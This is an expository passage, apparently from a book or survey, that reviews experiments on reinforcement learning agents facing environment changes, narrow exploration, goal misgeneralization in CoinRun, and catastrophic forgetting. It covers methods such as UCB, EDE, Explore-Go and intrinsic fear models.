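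Researchers found no existing study that changed all five parts of one environment while the agent kept learning, so they ran one. Their gridworld has 30 by 30 cells, ten obstacles and one target. At each step the agent sees the cells around it and moves one cell or stays put. They trained agents with DQN, which learns from stored past experience, and with A2C and PPO, which learn only from the current policy's latest experience. Each agent trained for 250 episodes, then one part of the environment changed and the agent trained for another 150. Before the change, the agents reached the target in 96% (DQN), 81% (A2C) and 73% (PPO) of episodes.

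In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the average success rate over the 150 episodes after the change, and the second is the success rate at the end. Both are means of five runs.

| Part | The change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent starts on the right side, not at the bottom | 55%, 48% | 72%, 81% | 59%, 62% |
| Observation | View shifts by one cell in both directions | 44%, 61% | 56%, 65% | 76%, 90% |
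| Execution of actions | Software rounds the numbers behind each choice | 87%, 77% | 82%, 78% | 81%, 83% |
| Dynamics | Obstacles move one cell per step | 80%, 91% | 59%, 44% | 46%, 40% |
| Reward | Moving costs more; obstacles and target count for less | 75%, 68% | 63%, 61% | 68%, 62% |

DQN did better with moving obstacles and PPO did better with the shifted view, so a developer who tested only one of these changes would choose the algorithm that did worse on the other. Many of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, because results varied widely across only five runs. But the gap between 91% and 40% with moving obstacles is large enough to undermine any general claim that PPO is more robust.

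The undisturbed copies are essential for measuring the effect of a change. PPO was still improving when the view shifted, and its average success rose from 73% to 76%, but the copies in the unchanged world did better. For DQN, the published averages imply that undisturbed agents succeeded about 99% of the time in the last 150 episodes, so even the mildest change lowered its success rate.

Wibowo and colleagues also combine damage and recovery into one score between 0 and 1:

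√(F · E) / (1 + (T/H)(1 − D)(1 − E))

E is the final success rate, and D is E minus the lowest success rate after the change. T is the number of episodes, out of H = 150, that the agent took to get back to 90% success, or H if it never did. F is the average success rate after the change, moved part of the way towards the average before it. With moving obstacles, this score is 0.84 for DQN and 0.39 for PPO.

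Of two agents that behave identically after a change, the one whose performance fell further can, oddly, get the better score, because F also reflects performance before the change. DQN averaged 44% with the shifted view, but its F was 64% because it had done so well beforehand. An agent that had been at 44% all along would have an F of 44%. The 90% target is also awkward for A2C and PPO, which hadn't reached it before the change.

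The separate measure of immediate damage is even less informative. It compares the success rate just before the change with the rate one episode later, but each rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one failure can lower it by at most two percentage points. DQN's rate drops by exactly two points when the starting side changes, which means that all five runs failed their first episode after the change. The averages in the table are a better guide to the damage.

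Changing the reward after training doesn't affect what a frozen policy does, because the policy uses rewards only during training. But it can change which behaviour is best for an agent that is still learning. Under the new rewards, each move gives −0.1 and reaching the target gives 1, so a walk of more than ten cells has a negative total reward. If standing still has no penalty, an agent that stops walking to distant targets has learned correctly, even though its success rate falls.

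Two of the five changes created problems that developers could have found beforehand in the original gridworld. Placing the agent on the right side would have exposed its weakness there. The agent could have walked to those cells during training, so this weakness is closer to poor exploration than to environment change. Developers could also have tested the rounded numbers. They could not have tested moving obstacles this way, because the original gridworld never produced any.

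### Relearning after a sudden change

How long recovery takes depends partly on whether the change makes the task harder, easier or just different. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* tests all three in gridworlds of 8 by 8 cells. The task becomes harder when a pool of lava on the short route to the goal becomes deadly, easier when the lava becomes safe, and just different when a door that used to open with a yellow key needs a blue one.

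The experiment compared three agents that had mastered the original task: a PPO agent, DreamerV2 and WorldCloner, the dissertation's own system. DreamerV2 learns a neural-network model of its world and trains its policy entirely on episodes imagined with that model. WorldCloner keeps its model as explicit rules and trains on both real and imagined episodes. The table gives the number of real steps each agent needed to get within 5% of its final performance, averaged over three runs.

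| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |

These numbers are very large for a world of 64 cells. An episode lasts at most 640 steps, so PPO needed the equivalent of more than 3,500 full-length episodes to learn that the other key opens the door. A warehouse robot that failed thousands of deliveries before adapting to a new door would be taken out of service. DreamerV2 needed far fewer real steps than PPO, but it made over 200 times as many policy updates as WorldCloner.

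DreamerV2 never used the new shortcut, even after 2.5 million further steps. Its old route round the lava still worked, so the agent kept taking that route and gathered no evidence that the lava was now safe. Its world model therefore continued to predict harm, and the imagined episodes did not encourage the agent to try the shortcut. A researcher who looked only for a drop in performance would have missed the error in the world model.

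A related experiment in the dissertation added eleven exploration methods, all built on PPO, to the comparison. Methods that inject randomness or reward varied experience tended to adapt fastest. One that adds noise to the network's weights relearned the key in 965,000 steps on average, compared with 1.5 million for plain PPO. These averages leave out runs that never mastered both versions of the task, so they overstate how well a developer should expect a single agent to adapt.

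### Knowing that something has changed

WorldCloner starts relearning when one of its rules makes two wrong predictions in a row. That works in a gridworld where the same action always has the same result. Real systems are noisier, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) found in a study of agents that manage computer services.

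One of the agents studied by Hamadanian and colleagues decides how long to wait for a slow server before sending a duplicate request to another. A short wait can help under one workload and cause congestion under another, so the agent needs to detect when the workload has changed. Generic change-point detectors learn a model of how the system normally responds and signal a change when the model no longer fits. Hamadanian and colleagues report that these detectors performed poorly on realistic workloads. Requests to three services in a production cluster sometimes rose smoothly, sometimes jumped and sometimes followed no visible pattern, and a detector can't easily distinguish a lasting change in workload from a brief disturbance.

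The remedy was to have engineers choose which features to monitor, such as the arrival rate and the types of job. When these features indicate a new workload, the agent explores once and trains a separate policy for it, so it doesn't forget the old one. If delays become dangerous, a simple default rule takes over. This worked better, but it depends on engineers knowing which features are likely to change, and they would not have thought to list glass doors for the robot.

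An agent can't detect some changes by watching alone. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time, with a camera that shows the correct side. After a change, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera image is mirrored, so the agent still sees "left" in 70% of episodes. It gets no sign of the change until it moves and the image shifts the wrong way.

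### Language-model agents and a rule that changes without notice

An agent built on a large language model could in principle do better, since it can reason about what it sees and run its own tests. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 256 simulated decision tasks in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. The models' weights stay fixed, so an agent has to adapt by using the information it gathers during the task.

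In each task the agent handles 96 cases in 12 batches of eight. A case consists of eight numbers, such as the labour hours left on an order, and the agent chooses one of four actions of increasing strength. A hidden rule sets the payoffs using only three of the eight numbers, each of which favours either stronger or weaker action. Before each batch, the agent may invent test cases and see the payoff of every action. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. A different number replaces one of the three, and another reverses its direction. The agent keeps its test results and its record of payoffs, but it can no longer see the details of past cases.

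Wang and colleagues scaled their main score so that random choices average 0 and perfect choices get 100. They ran seven of the eight models again without changing the rule. They also asked each agent which numbers mattered, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. The last column shows how often the two answers were identical.

| Model | Score with the change | Score without it | Identical answers |
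|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3 | – | 12.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 62.5 | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 67.6 | 29.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 50.6 | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 41.1 | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 22.8 | 44.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 12.4 | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 8.7 | 33.3% |

Six of the models had learned enough for their scores to drop after the change, by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch. By the last two batches, their scores had partly recovered but were still between 6.9 and 19.2 points below their earlier level.

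Yet removing the change raised the overall score by only 5.3 points on average across the seven models. Keeping past cases in view while leaving the change in place raised it by 10.3. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in learning the rule at all, which is a problem of exploration and learning rather than environment change. Forcing the agents to run more tests didn't help. The average score fell by 1.4 points, which could be chance. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agents choose uninformative tests, but they didn't measure this directly.

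Across all models, the agents gave identical answers before and after the change in 36.3% of the 2,037 episodes in which they completed both assessments. This figure combines two failures. Some agents had found the right rule and kept giving it after it stopped being true. Others had never identified the number that later changed, so they had nothing to revise. Only 23.8% of the answers given before the change named exactly the right three numbers.

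An agent can give a different answer without having noticed the change. Llama-3.1-8B repeated its answers less often than GPT-6 Luna, but it never identified the whole change correctly, so its answers probably varied regardless of the change. Across all models, agents got both parts of the change right in 6.8% of episodes, and even Gemini-3.8-Flash did so in only 19.5%. Agents recognised a new number far more often than a reversed direction.

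In one manufacturing task, GPT-6 Sol was scheduling production when the rule changed, turning a rising output trend from a reason for milder action into a reason for stronger action. The agent ran two tests that differed only in this trend, and the payoffs shifted towards stronger action when the trend was higher, but it missed the reversal. Then, in a case with a steeply falling trend, it chose the strongest action, as the old rule would suggest, and received a payoff of −0.33 when the best choice would have given 0.50. At the end, it correctly named the number that had been added to the rule but still gave the old direction for the trend.

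These results cover two kinds of change, always made together, and the eight models don't include flagships such as GPT-6 Astra. The stronger models in the table noticed more, so flagships may well do better.

### The moved coin

The agents described so far mostly got worse at their task when the world changed, but an agent can also stay skilful and pursue the wrong goal. The best-known demonstration is an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022; first posted in 2021). The experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward.

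In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The terrain and the enemies varied, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then froze the policy and put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, dodging enemies as skillfully as before.

The agent could still get past obstacles because they were of the same kind as in training, and the variety of levels had forced it to learn general ways of doing so. But training had not forced it to learn to seek the coin, because getting the coin and going right led to the same place in every training level. Going right seems to have been easier to learn.

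Scores on the training levels could not have revealed this, because a policy that seeks the coin and a policy that runs right both reach the coin and collect 10. Adding a million more training levels would not distinguish the two policies. Neither would testing on new levels from the same generator, a common check for overfitting, because the coin is at the far right in those too. This is a real example of the two-worlds argument, since the training levels are equally consistent with a designer who wants coins and a designer who wants the agent to reach the end.

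Looking inside the agent would have given a misleading answer here. Besides its policy, the agent had a "critic", a part of the network that estimates future reward during training. The critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible, which suggests that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through, away from the place its critic rated highest.

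More varied training levels would have helped a great deal, provided the coin's position was among the things that varied. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the tests. Even without retraining, testing the agent on a few levels with a moved coin would have quickly revealed the problem. Moving the coin needs only a small change to the level generator. Later researchers also moved the coin to study whether an agent can learn when to ask a mentor for help.

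A little variety in training isn't always enough, however. In a maze game, the agent learned to run to the top right corner, where the cheese had always been. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random inside a region around that corner, and enlarged the region in steps. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though this sometimes led them to the wrong cell.

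The developers also have to think of the right thing to vary. In another maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The target's position had been random in training, but the target had always been both yellow and a line. In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent collected every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. To catch this beforehand, a developer would have had to suspect that the ratio of keys to chests mattered.

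## Experiments that leave parts of the environment unexplored

A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own training data by acting, so what it has learned so far affects what data it gets next. This doesn't happen when a program learns to recognise photographs that someone else has supplied. Once the agent finds a way to earn reward, training makes that behaviour more likely, so most of the next batch of data comes from the same parts of the environment and the policy improves mainly there. The agent can finish training with an excellent score and almost no experience of the rest of its environment.

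Researchers study poor exploration by keeping the environment unchanged and varying how widely an agent explores during training. They then start the agent somewhere it could have visited during training but may not have.

### Two rules for exploring

Many agents learn a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which estimates the total future reward after taking that action. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value may never try anything else, like the agent from the earlier example that kept to the middle of three routes. The simplest remedy is called ε-greedy exploration:

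- with probability 1 − ε, take the action with the highest Q(s, a)
- with probability ε, take an action at random

The random moves ignore the agent's history, so an action it has tried a thousand times is as likely to come up as one it has never tried. Count-based exploration uses that history. One version is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", in which the agent takes the action with the highest

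Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a))

Here t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has used action a in state s, and c sets the weight of exploration relative to reward. The bonus shrinks each time the agent tries the action and grows slowly while it doesn't. E3 and R-MAX instead compare the count with a fixed threshold.

### A grid of 25 cells

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two rules on a grid of 5 by 5 cells. In training, the agent starts in the corner (0, 0) and can move one cell in any of four directions. Reaching the goal in the corner (4, 0) gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, while every other move costs 0.04. The best policy goes straight along the edge in four moves, and the first three cost 0.04 each, so the highest possible return is

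2 − 3 × 0.04 = 1.88

In the test, the agent starts in the corner (0, 4) instead. The goal is now eight moves away, so the highest possible return is

2 − 7 × 0.04 = 1.72

Nothing else changes. On the training path, the agent needs to make good decisions in only four cells: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). It can choose badly in the other 20 and still get a perfect score of 1.88. When it starts from the new corner, it also has to choose well in at least four of those 20. For example, it could go through (0, 4), (0, 3), (0, 2) and (0, 1), which lead back to the training start.

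Jiang and colleagues tried ten settings of ε and ten of c, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, and reported the setting of each rule that did best in the test. Both agents quickly learned the best training path. When started from the new corner, the UCB agent reliably found the best route, while the ε-greedy agent did much worse and its results varied widely from run to run.

If ε is 0.1 and the agent already prefers to head for the goal, it steps towards the unused corner only by chance, with probability 0.1/4, and the chance of four such steps in a row is about 1 in 2.6 million. Longer routes to the corner raise the chance of reaching it a little, and the agent wanders more before it first finds the goal, but it still gathers little experience in the corner. For the UCB agent with c = 45, the best setting, an action tried four times has a bonus of about 59 after 1,000 steps, and one tried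 16 times has a bonus of about 30. No action is worth more than 2, so the agent takes the less familiar one. It wastes many moves this way during training, but in the test it drops the bonus and follows the values it has learned.

Raising ε helps, and the best value was 0.9, the highest in the experiment. At 0.9, nine moves in ten are random, and the chance of walking straight to the far corner is about 1 in 390 per episode. The agent therefore probably gets there several times in 1,000 episodes, but it still did far worse than the UCB agent.

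Part of the reason lies in how the agent learns. After each move, both agents update the value of that move by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is a small step size and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. One update can carry the value of the goal back by only one cell, so an agent that has been to the far corner a few times may have learned almost nothing there. Jiang and colleagues also tested two methods that learn from whole episodes, a policy-gradient method and Sarsa(λ). Both explore crudely, but they did better than the ε-greedy agent, though still not as well as UCB. Even on a grid of 25 cells, then, the failure is partly poor exploration and partly slow learning from rare visits.

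The two problems are also linked in theory. Jiang and colleagues cite a result on how many steps this kind of learning needs before every value is close to correct. The number is proportional to 1/μ, where μ is the share of its time that the agent spends on the least frequent combination of state and action. If that share halves, the agent needs about twice as many steps.

By the two sorting questions, this failure is mostly poor exploration, although Jiang and colleagues describe the test as a new environment. The grid, the goal and the rules were the same as in training, and the agent could have walked from the training start to any test cell in eight moves or fewer. A developer could easily have found the failure beforehand by starting the trained agent in each of the 24 cells other than the goal and watching what it did.

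In another experiment, on a 7 by 7 grid, the agent starts in the same place as in training, but a wind that was absent in training now blows it two cells off course with a probability of 40%. This is an environment change, yet the agent that had explored more widely again did better, because it had already visited the cells the wind blew it into. Similarly, a warehouse robot that has practised in every aisle is better prepared for a closure that was not in the simulator, because the detour takes it through places it knows.

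### From the grid to video games

Visit counts are of little use when the agent sees images, so Jiang and colleagues built EDE, a method that uses disagreement between predictions instead. The agent's network has five output sections, and each predicts a range of possible returns for every action. If the five predictions differ, the agent probably lacks data. If they agree on a wide range, the outcome depends on chance and more visits won't help, so EDE adds a bonus only for disagreement. Two older methods that explored wherever total uncertainty was high, including the part due to chance, did worse than a standard agent that used neither.

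EDE also runs 64 copies of the agent at once, with bonuses of different sizes, so some copies keep exploring after others have settled on a good policy. This helps keep the network from losing what it learned about places it no longer visits.

The experiments used Procgen, a set of 16 computer-generated games that includes CoinRun. Each agent trained on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and then played new levels. EDE's median score on the new levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the method it builds on. EDE beat PPO on eight of the 16 games and scored lower on the rest. The table gives average scores for five of the games.

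| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | EDE, training levels | EDE, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

These scores are weaker evidence than the grid results. In Bigfish, EDE scored about 18 points more than PPO on both the training levels and the new levels, so the drop from training levels to new ones was almost the same for both methods. Better exploration may have made EDE better at the game without teaching it anything extra about situations that the training levels didn't require. Jiang and colleagues also consider this explanation and point out that both explanations could be true. In Miner, EDE barely learned to play.

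They also tested EDE on Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. They changed only how an existing agent, Rainbow, explores. After a million steps, the modified agent scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for the original, which is clearer evidence that exploration made the difference. But Crafter has no separate set of test worlds, so the result reflects how fast an agent learns rather than how well it copes with unfamiliar levels.

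### Lava on unseen levels

An agent can also miss situations because its developers trained it on too few levels. OATML (2019), a machine-learning research group at the University of Oxford, studied how often this leads to disaster. Its agents trained on a limited number of levels and then, with no further learning, played new levels from the same source. Some agents that performed perfectly in training walked into lava on the new levels.

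In the simpler experiment, the agent moved through a maze of walls and lava towards a goal. OATML tried two safeguards. The first was an ensemble of nine networks that each estimate the value of every action. The agent follows their average, so if one network overestimates the value of stepping into lava, its error counts for less. The second was a classifier that predicts the probability that the chosen action will be catastrophic and blocks the action if that probability is above 50%. Both safeguards reduced the number of catastrophes, even with few training levels, and the agent reached the goal as often as before.

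Averaging did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun. A jump can end in lava about five steps later, and the agent can't change where it lands once it is in the air. OATML suspects that averaging made the agent's choices less consistent from one step to the next, so it started a jump under one plan and continued under another. In the maze, a bad step has an immediate effect, and the agent doesn't need to stick to a plan.

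The ensemble was more useful in CoinRun as a warning. OATML trained five agents, ran them on 1,000 new levels, and tested whether the average and spread of their value estimates could predict a catastrophe, so that a human could take over. With ten training levels and one step of warning, using both the average and the spread gave better predictions than using the average alone. Adding the spread helped less with ten steps of warning, and less still when the agents had trained on 200 levels. One step of warning may be too late for a human to help, because an agent that close to the lava is usually already in the air.

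These failures come from gaps in training coverage. The same generator produced the training and test levels, so any test level could have been drawn for training. Developers could find such failures by generating another thousand levels before release, which is essentially what OATML did. By contrast, the original generator could not have produced the CoinRun levels with the moved coin.

More recent agents train on far more levels than these did, which makes gaps rarer. It doesn't remove them, because even a large set of levels can miss rare situations.

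### When exploration helps beyond its own reach

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, found that exploration during training can help an agent even in places that training can't reach, so its benefit doesn't come only from visiting places in advance. They call a state reachable if some sequence of actions from a training start has a chance of leading to it. An agent could pass any test on reachable states by memorising the right action for each one, without generalising, but that memory wouldn't help it in an unreachable state.

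In one example, an agent has to reach the goal in the middle of a cross-shaped grid. In each of the four training tasks, it starts at the end of a different arm and the background has a different colour. If the agent takes only the best path in each task, it can choose every move from the colour alone. It might always move down on a red background and left on a blue one. A policy that relies on colour therefore gets a perfect training score, but it has no basis for choosing a move when the test uses a fifth colour.

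The agent can also step from the end of one arm to the end of the next. If it wanders before it heads for the goal, it will see the red background on all four arms, and the right move on red is different on each arm. Colour then no longer predicts the right action, but position still does, so the agent has to learn to use position.

Explore-Go makes the agent wander in this way by beginning each episode with a random number of exploratory steps, up to eight in this grid. The learning algorithm ignores those steps and treats the agent's position after them as its start. Weltevrede and colleagues compared this with ordinary PPO over 100 runs. Both did about equally well on the training tasks, although Explore-Go took longer to learn them. On the new colour, PPO was unreliable and Explore-Go did significantly better.

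No action changes the background colour, so the agent could not have reached the fifth task from the four training tasks. Under the sorting questions this is an environment change, yet the agent failed because it had poorly explored places it could reach in training. The two causes are therefore less distinct than their definitions make them appear. A developer could have discovered that the agent relied on colour without testing the new colour, by starting it on the "wrong" arm for its background colour.

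Exploration can correct a misleading pattern only if the training environment contains exceptions to it. The CoinRun levels with the fixed coin had no such exceptions, so even an agent that explored them fully would have found no evidence that the coin and the end of the level were different goals.

On Procgen, with exploratory phases of up to 200 steps, Weltevrede and colleagues found no significant difference between Explore-Go and PPO on 11 of the 16 games. Explore-Go appeared to do better on three and slightly worse on two. In the three games where it did better, other objects move on their own, so the agent meets new situations even if it hardly moves. The researchers suspect that their exploring agent did not explore very well in the other games.

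A follow-up, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024), suggests another reason why extra exploration sometimes helps less than expected. When random moves were added to the stored experience of a DQN agent in a world of four connected rooms, the agent did slightly better on unseen layouts, but its value estimates for the training layouts became less accurate. It had seen more states without enough experience to learn their values. Explore-Go performed better on the unseen layouts and kept the errors low, probably because the agent continues from each new place and learns what happens next. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of seeing more states from the effect of estimating their values better.

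### Language-model agents that narrow as they learn

Reinforcement learning can narrow what an agent tries, even when the agent is built on a language model and starts with a great deal of knowledge from text. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, trained small models on three text-based puzzles: Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets; FrozenLake, where the player crosses slippery ice without falling into holes; and a small version of Sudoku.

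The table shows, as percentages, how often a model solved a puzzle in one attempt and how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded, before and after 1,000 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning. The second figure can be much higher than the first if the eight attempts differ.

| Model | Sokoban, one attempt | Sokoban, eight attempts | FrozenLake, one attempt | FrozenLake, eight attempts |
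|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.5 → 16.9 | 25.8 → 35.9 | 8.1 → 22.8 | 32.8 → 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.3 → 25.6 | 47.3 → 34.0 | 17.2 → 22.1 | 49.2 → 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.5 → 31.4 | 35.9 → 35.5 | 6.9 → 7.6 | 26.9 → 16.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8.3 → 21.2 | 33.2 → 39.8 | 10.2 → 10.8 | 41.0 → 24.6 |

Every model got better at solving a puzzle in one attempt. On FrozenLake, every model also got worse at solving a puzzle within eight attempts, so the trained models could no longer solve some puzzles that the untrained models sometimes could. Chen and colleagues call this "exploration collapse". That description does not fit every result on Sokoban, where two of the models improved on both measures. On Sudoku, the 1.5B Qwen model solved 11.3% of puzzles within eight attempts before training and none afterward, while the other models solved none even before training. Each figure comes from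 a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The models did not narrow in this way on a text-based household game or a simulated shopping site, which resemble the text they had learned from. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the narrowing to unfamiliarity, arguing that a model that can't interpret a grid of symbols settles on the few moves that happen to work. To fix this, they let the model play, trained it to describe the current state and predict the next one, and only then trained it for reward. The 1.5B model then solved 59.8% of Sokoban puzzles in one attempt and 69.5% in eight.

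The improved agents visited fewer distinct states, about 25 in Sokoban compared with 40, but 48% of those states lay on a path to success, up from 12.5%. The agents had become better at choosing where to go, so the number of places an agent has visited is a poor guide to how well it has explored. The training also required the true state of the game at every step, which is available in a simulator but usually not in a real warehouse.

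In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured exploration more directly than success over eight attempts does. They placed agents in text worlds with no task and 100 steps to look around. They listed the places, objects and possible interactions that a competent explorer should discover, and counted the share each agent found. Agents trained only to complete tasks often stopped exploring early, covered a limited part of the world, or kept returning to a few familiar states. Agents found more and completed more tasks when their task training alternated with training that rewards discovery.

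An agent can complete its tasks and still know little about its environment. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with a method called Task2Quiz. Agents attempted 224 tasks, chosen to take them through as many rooms and objects as possible, in 30 text-adventure worlds, and then answered 1,967 questions about those worlds. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed only 34% of the tasks but answered 59% correctly.

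GPT-5.1 scored highest on where things are (63%) and lowest on hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked (36%). An agent learns that a box is locked only by trying to open it, and its task gives it no reason to try boxes it doesn't need. Liu and colleagues conclude that a lack of exploration, more than poor memory, is the main bottleneck.

That is plausible, but the quiz can't establish it. If an agent never did what would have revealed an answer, the scoring marks the question as unanswerable and gives the agent credit for recognising this. An agent that never touched the box should therefore lose nothing if it admits that it doesn't know. Some of the low scores on hidden properties may come from guessing rather than from a failure to explore. The same rule makes it hard to interpret the comparison between GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B, because an agent that completes fewer tasks may face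 more unanswerable questions.

Agents also fail to use what they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in agents' environments. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. Some agents may have had good reason to avoid the solution, since a ready-made answer can look like a trap or a way of cheating. But if most failed to take in something they weren't expecting, more exploration would not have helped.

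## Experiments on limited capacity and forgetting

Insufficient learning can mean that an agent had too little training on a situation, that its model lacked the capacity to fit the situation along with everything else, or that later training overwrote what it had learned. A warehouse robot could fail on an oil spill for any of these reasons, and a video of the failure would not show which one was responsible.

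Developers can distinguish the three by changing the training and then testing the robot on spills again.

| Reason for the failure | Test | Result that points to this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training | Train longer on spills | Performance on spills keeps improving |
| Limited capacity | Train a larger model on the same data | The larger model copes, and the smaller one never does |
| Overwriting by later training | Test copies saved earlier in training | An earlier copy copes, and the final one doesn't |

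Engineers call the saved copies checkpoints. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment to the network, so another test for overwriting is to set it to zero and see whether the failures stop.

Any one of these tests can mislead. A larger model may also learn faster, so its success might only mean that the smaller one needed more training. A model with no spare capacity may overwrite one skill to make room for another, and an earlier checkpoint will then pass the test even though the underlying problem is capacity. But developers can run all the tests in the training environment, without knowing anything about the deployment site.

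### How a network forgets

Forgetting comes from the way a neural network stores what it learns. Bagus (2022), in *A Study of Continual Learning Methods for Q-Learning*, points out that updating a table of states and actions changes only one entry, whereas updating a network changes all of its adjustable weights. Learning about one state can therefore change how the agent behaves in another.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, describe a game small enough to work through by hand. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then walks left to bring it home. Its observation o is −c on the way out and +c on the way back. The whole model has two adjustable numbers, w and b:

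probability of stepping right = σ(w·o + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Suppose that c is 0.5, that w and b start at zero, and that the agent first trains only on the way back.

1. Each update lowers b by some amount and lowers w by half as much, because the observation is 0.5. Training continues until w = −1.6 and b = −3.2. On the way back, w·o + b is then −4, so the agent correctly steps left 98% of the time.
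2. The agent now trains only on the way out, where it should step right. The observation is −0.5, so each update raises b and lowers w by half as much. Training continues until w = −4.16 and b = 1.92. On the way out, w·o + b is now +4, and the agent correctly steps right 98% of the time.
3. On the way back, w·o + b has become −0.16, so the agent steps left only 54% of the time. It has almost completely forgotten how to go home, although nothing in its recent training concerned the way home.

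The model had enough capacity for both trips. With w = −8 and b = 0, it would choose correctly 98% of the time in each direction, and training on both trips together would push it towards such a solution. A model with only b would have limited capacity, because it would have to give the same probability in both directions. If the agent had stopped its first training when w·o + b was only −0.4, it would have stepped left 60% of the time, and more training would have fixed this.

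How much the agent forgets depends on how different the model's inputs are in the two situations. If c were 1, the changes to w and b in the second step would cancel out exactly on the way back, and the agent would forget nothing. Wołczyk and colleagues found more forgetting when c was smaller. They also found more when the apple was further away, because the agent then seldom reached the return trip early in training.

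### Forgetting a danger by avoiding it

A good policy can itself cause forgetting, because it keeps the agent away from danger. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) describe how this happens in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, first posted in 2016. After some accidents, the agent learns to avoid the states that lead to them, so those states disappear from its new experience. Updates for other states then gradually change the network's estimates for the dangerous ones, and no new experience corrects them. Eventually the agent returns to the dangerous states, has another accident, and learns to avoid them again.

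Storing old experience delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it. If an agent has 100 accidents in its first 10,000 steps and none afterwards, accidents make up 1% of its stored experience at that point but only 0.01% after a million steps. Many agents also discard their oldest experience to save memory. A larger penalty for accidents doesn't help once the agent no longer trains on any examples of them.

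Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, starts each episode somewhere in the middle half, and moves about 0.01 left or right each turn. The reward for each turn equals the player's position, so it is larger higher up the hill, but a player who goes past either end falls off. The solution is to move right below some threshold and left above it. A DQN agent, which learns from stored experience, quickly found a good policy, but with further training it came to always move right and began falling off again. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, DQN also kept failing, and its accident rate settled at a constant level.

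The proposed remedy was a second network, the "fear model", which predicts whether an accident will happen within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states and never discards the dangerous ones. The method subtracts a penalty from the main agent's estimate of future reward, equal to the predicted probability of an accident multiplied by a weight λ. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 episodes. A simpler remedy, training the ordinary agent more often on its stored accidents, did not improve on plain DQN.

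The fear model has to warn the agent early enough to prevent failure. When it predicted only a few steps ahead in Cart-Pole, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing, because the warning sometimes came too late to keep the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues therefore used 20 steps in Cart-Pole and five in Adventure Seeker. In the video game Seaquest, agents with a fear model scored higher than those without one but died about as often.

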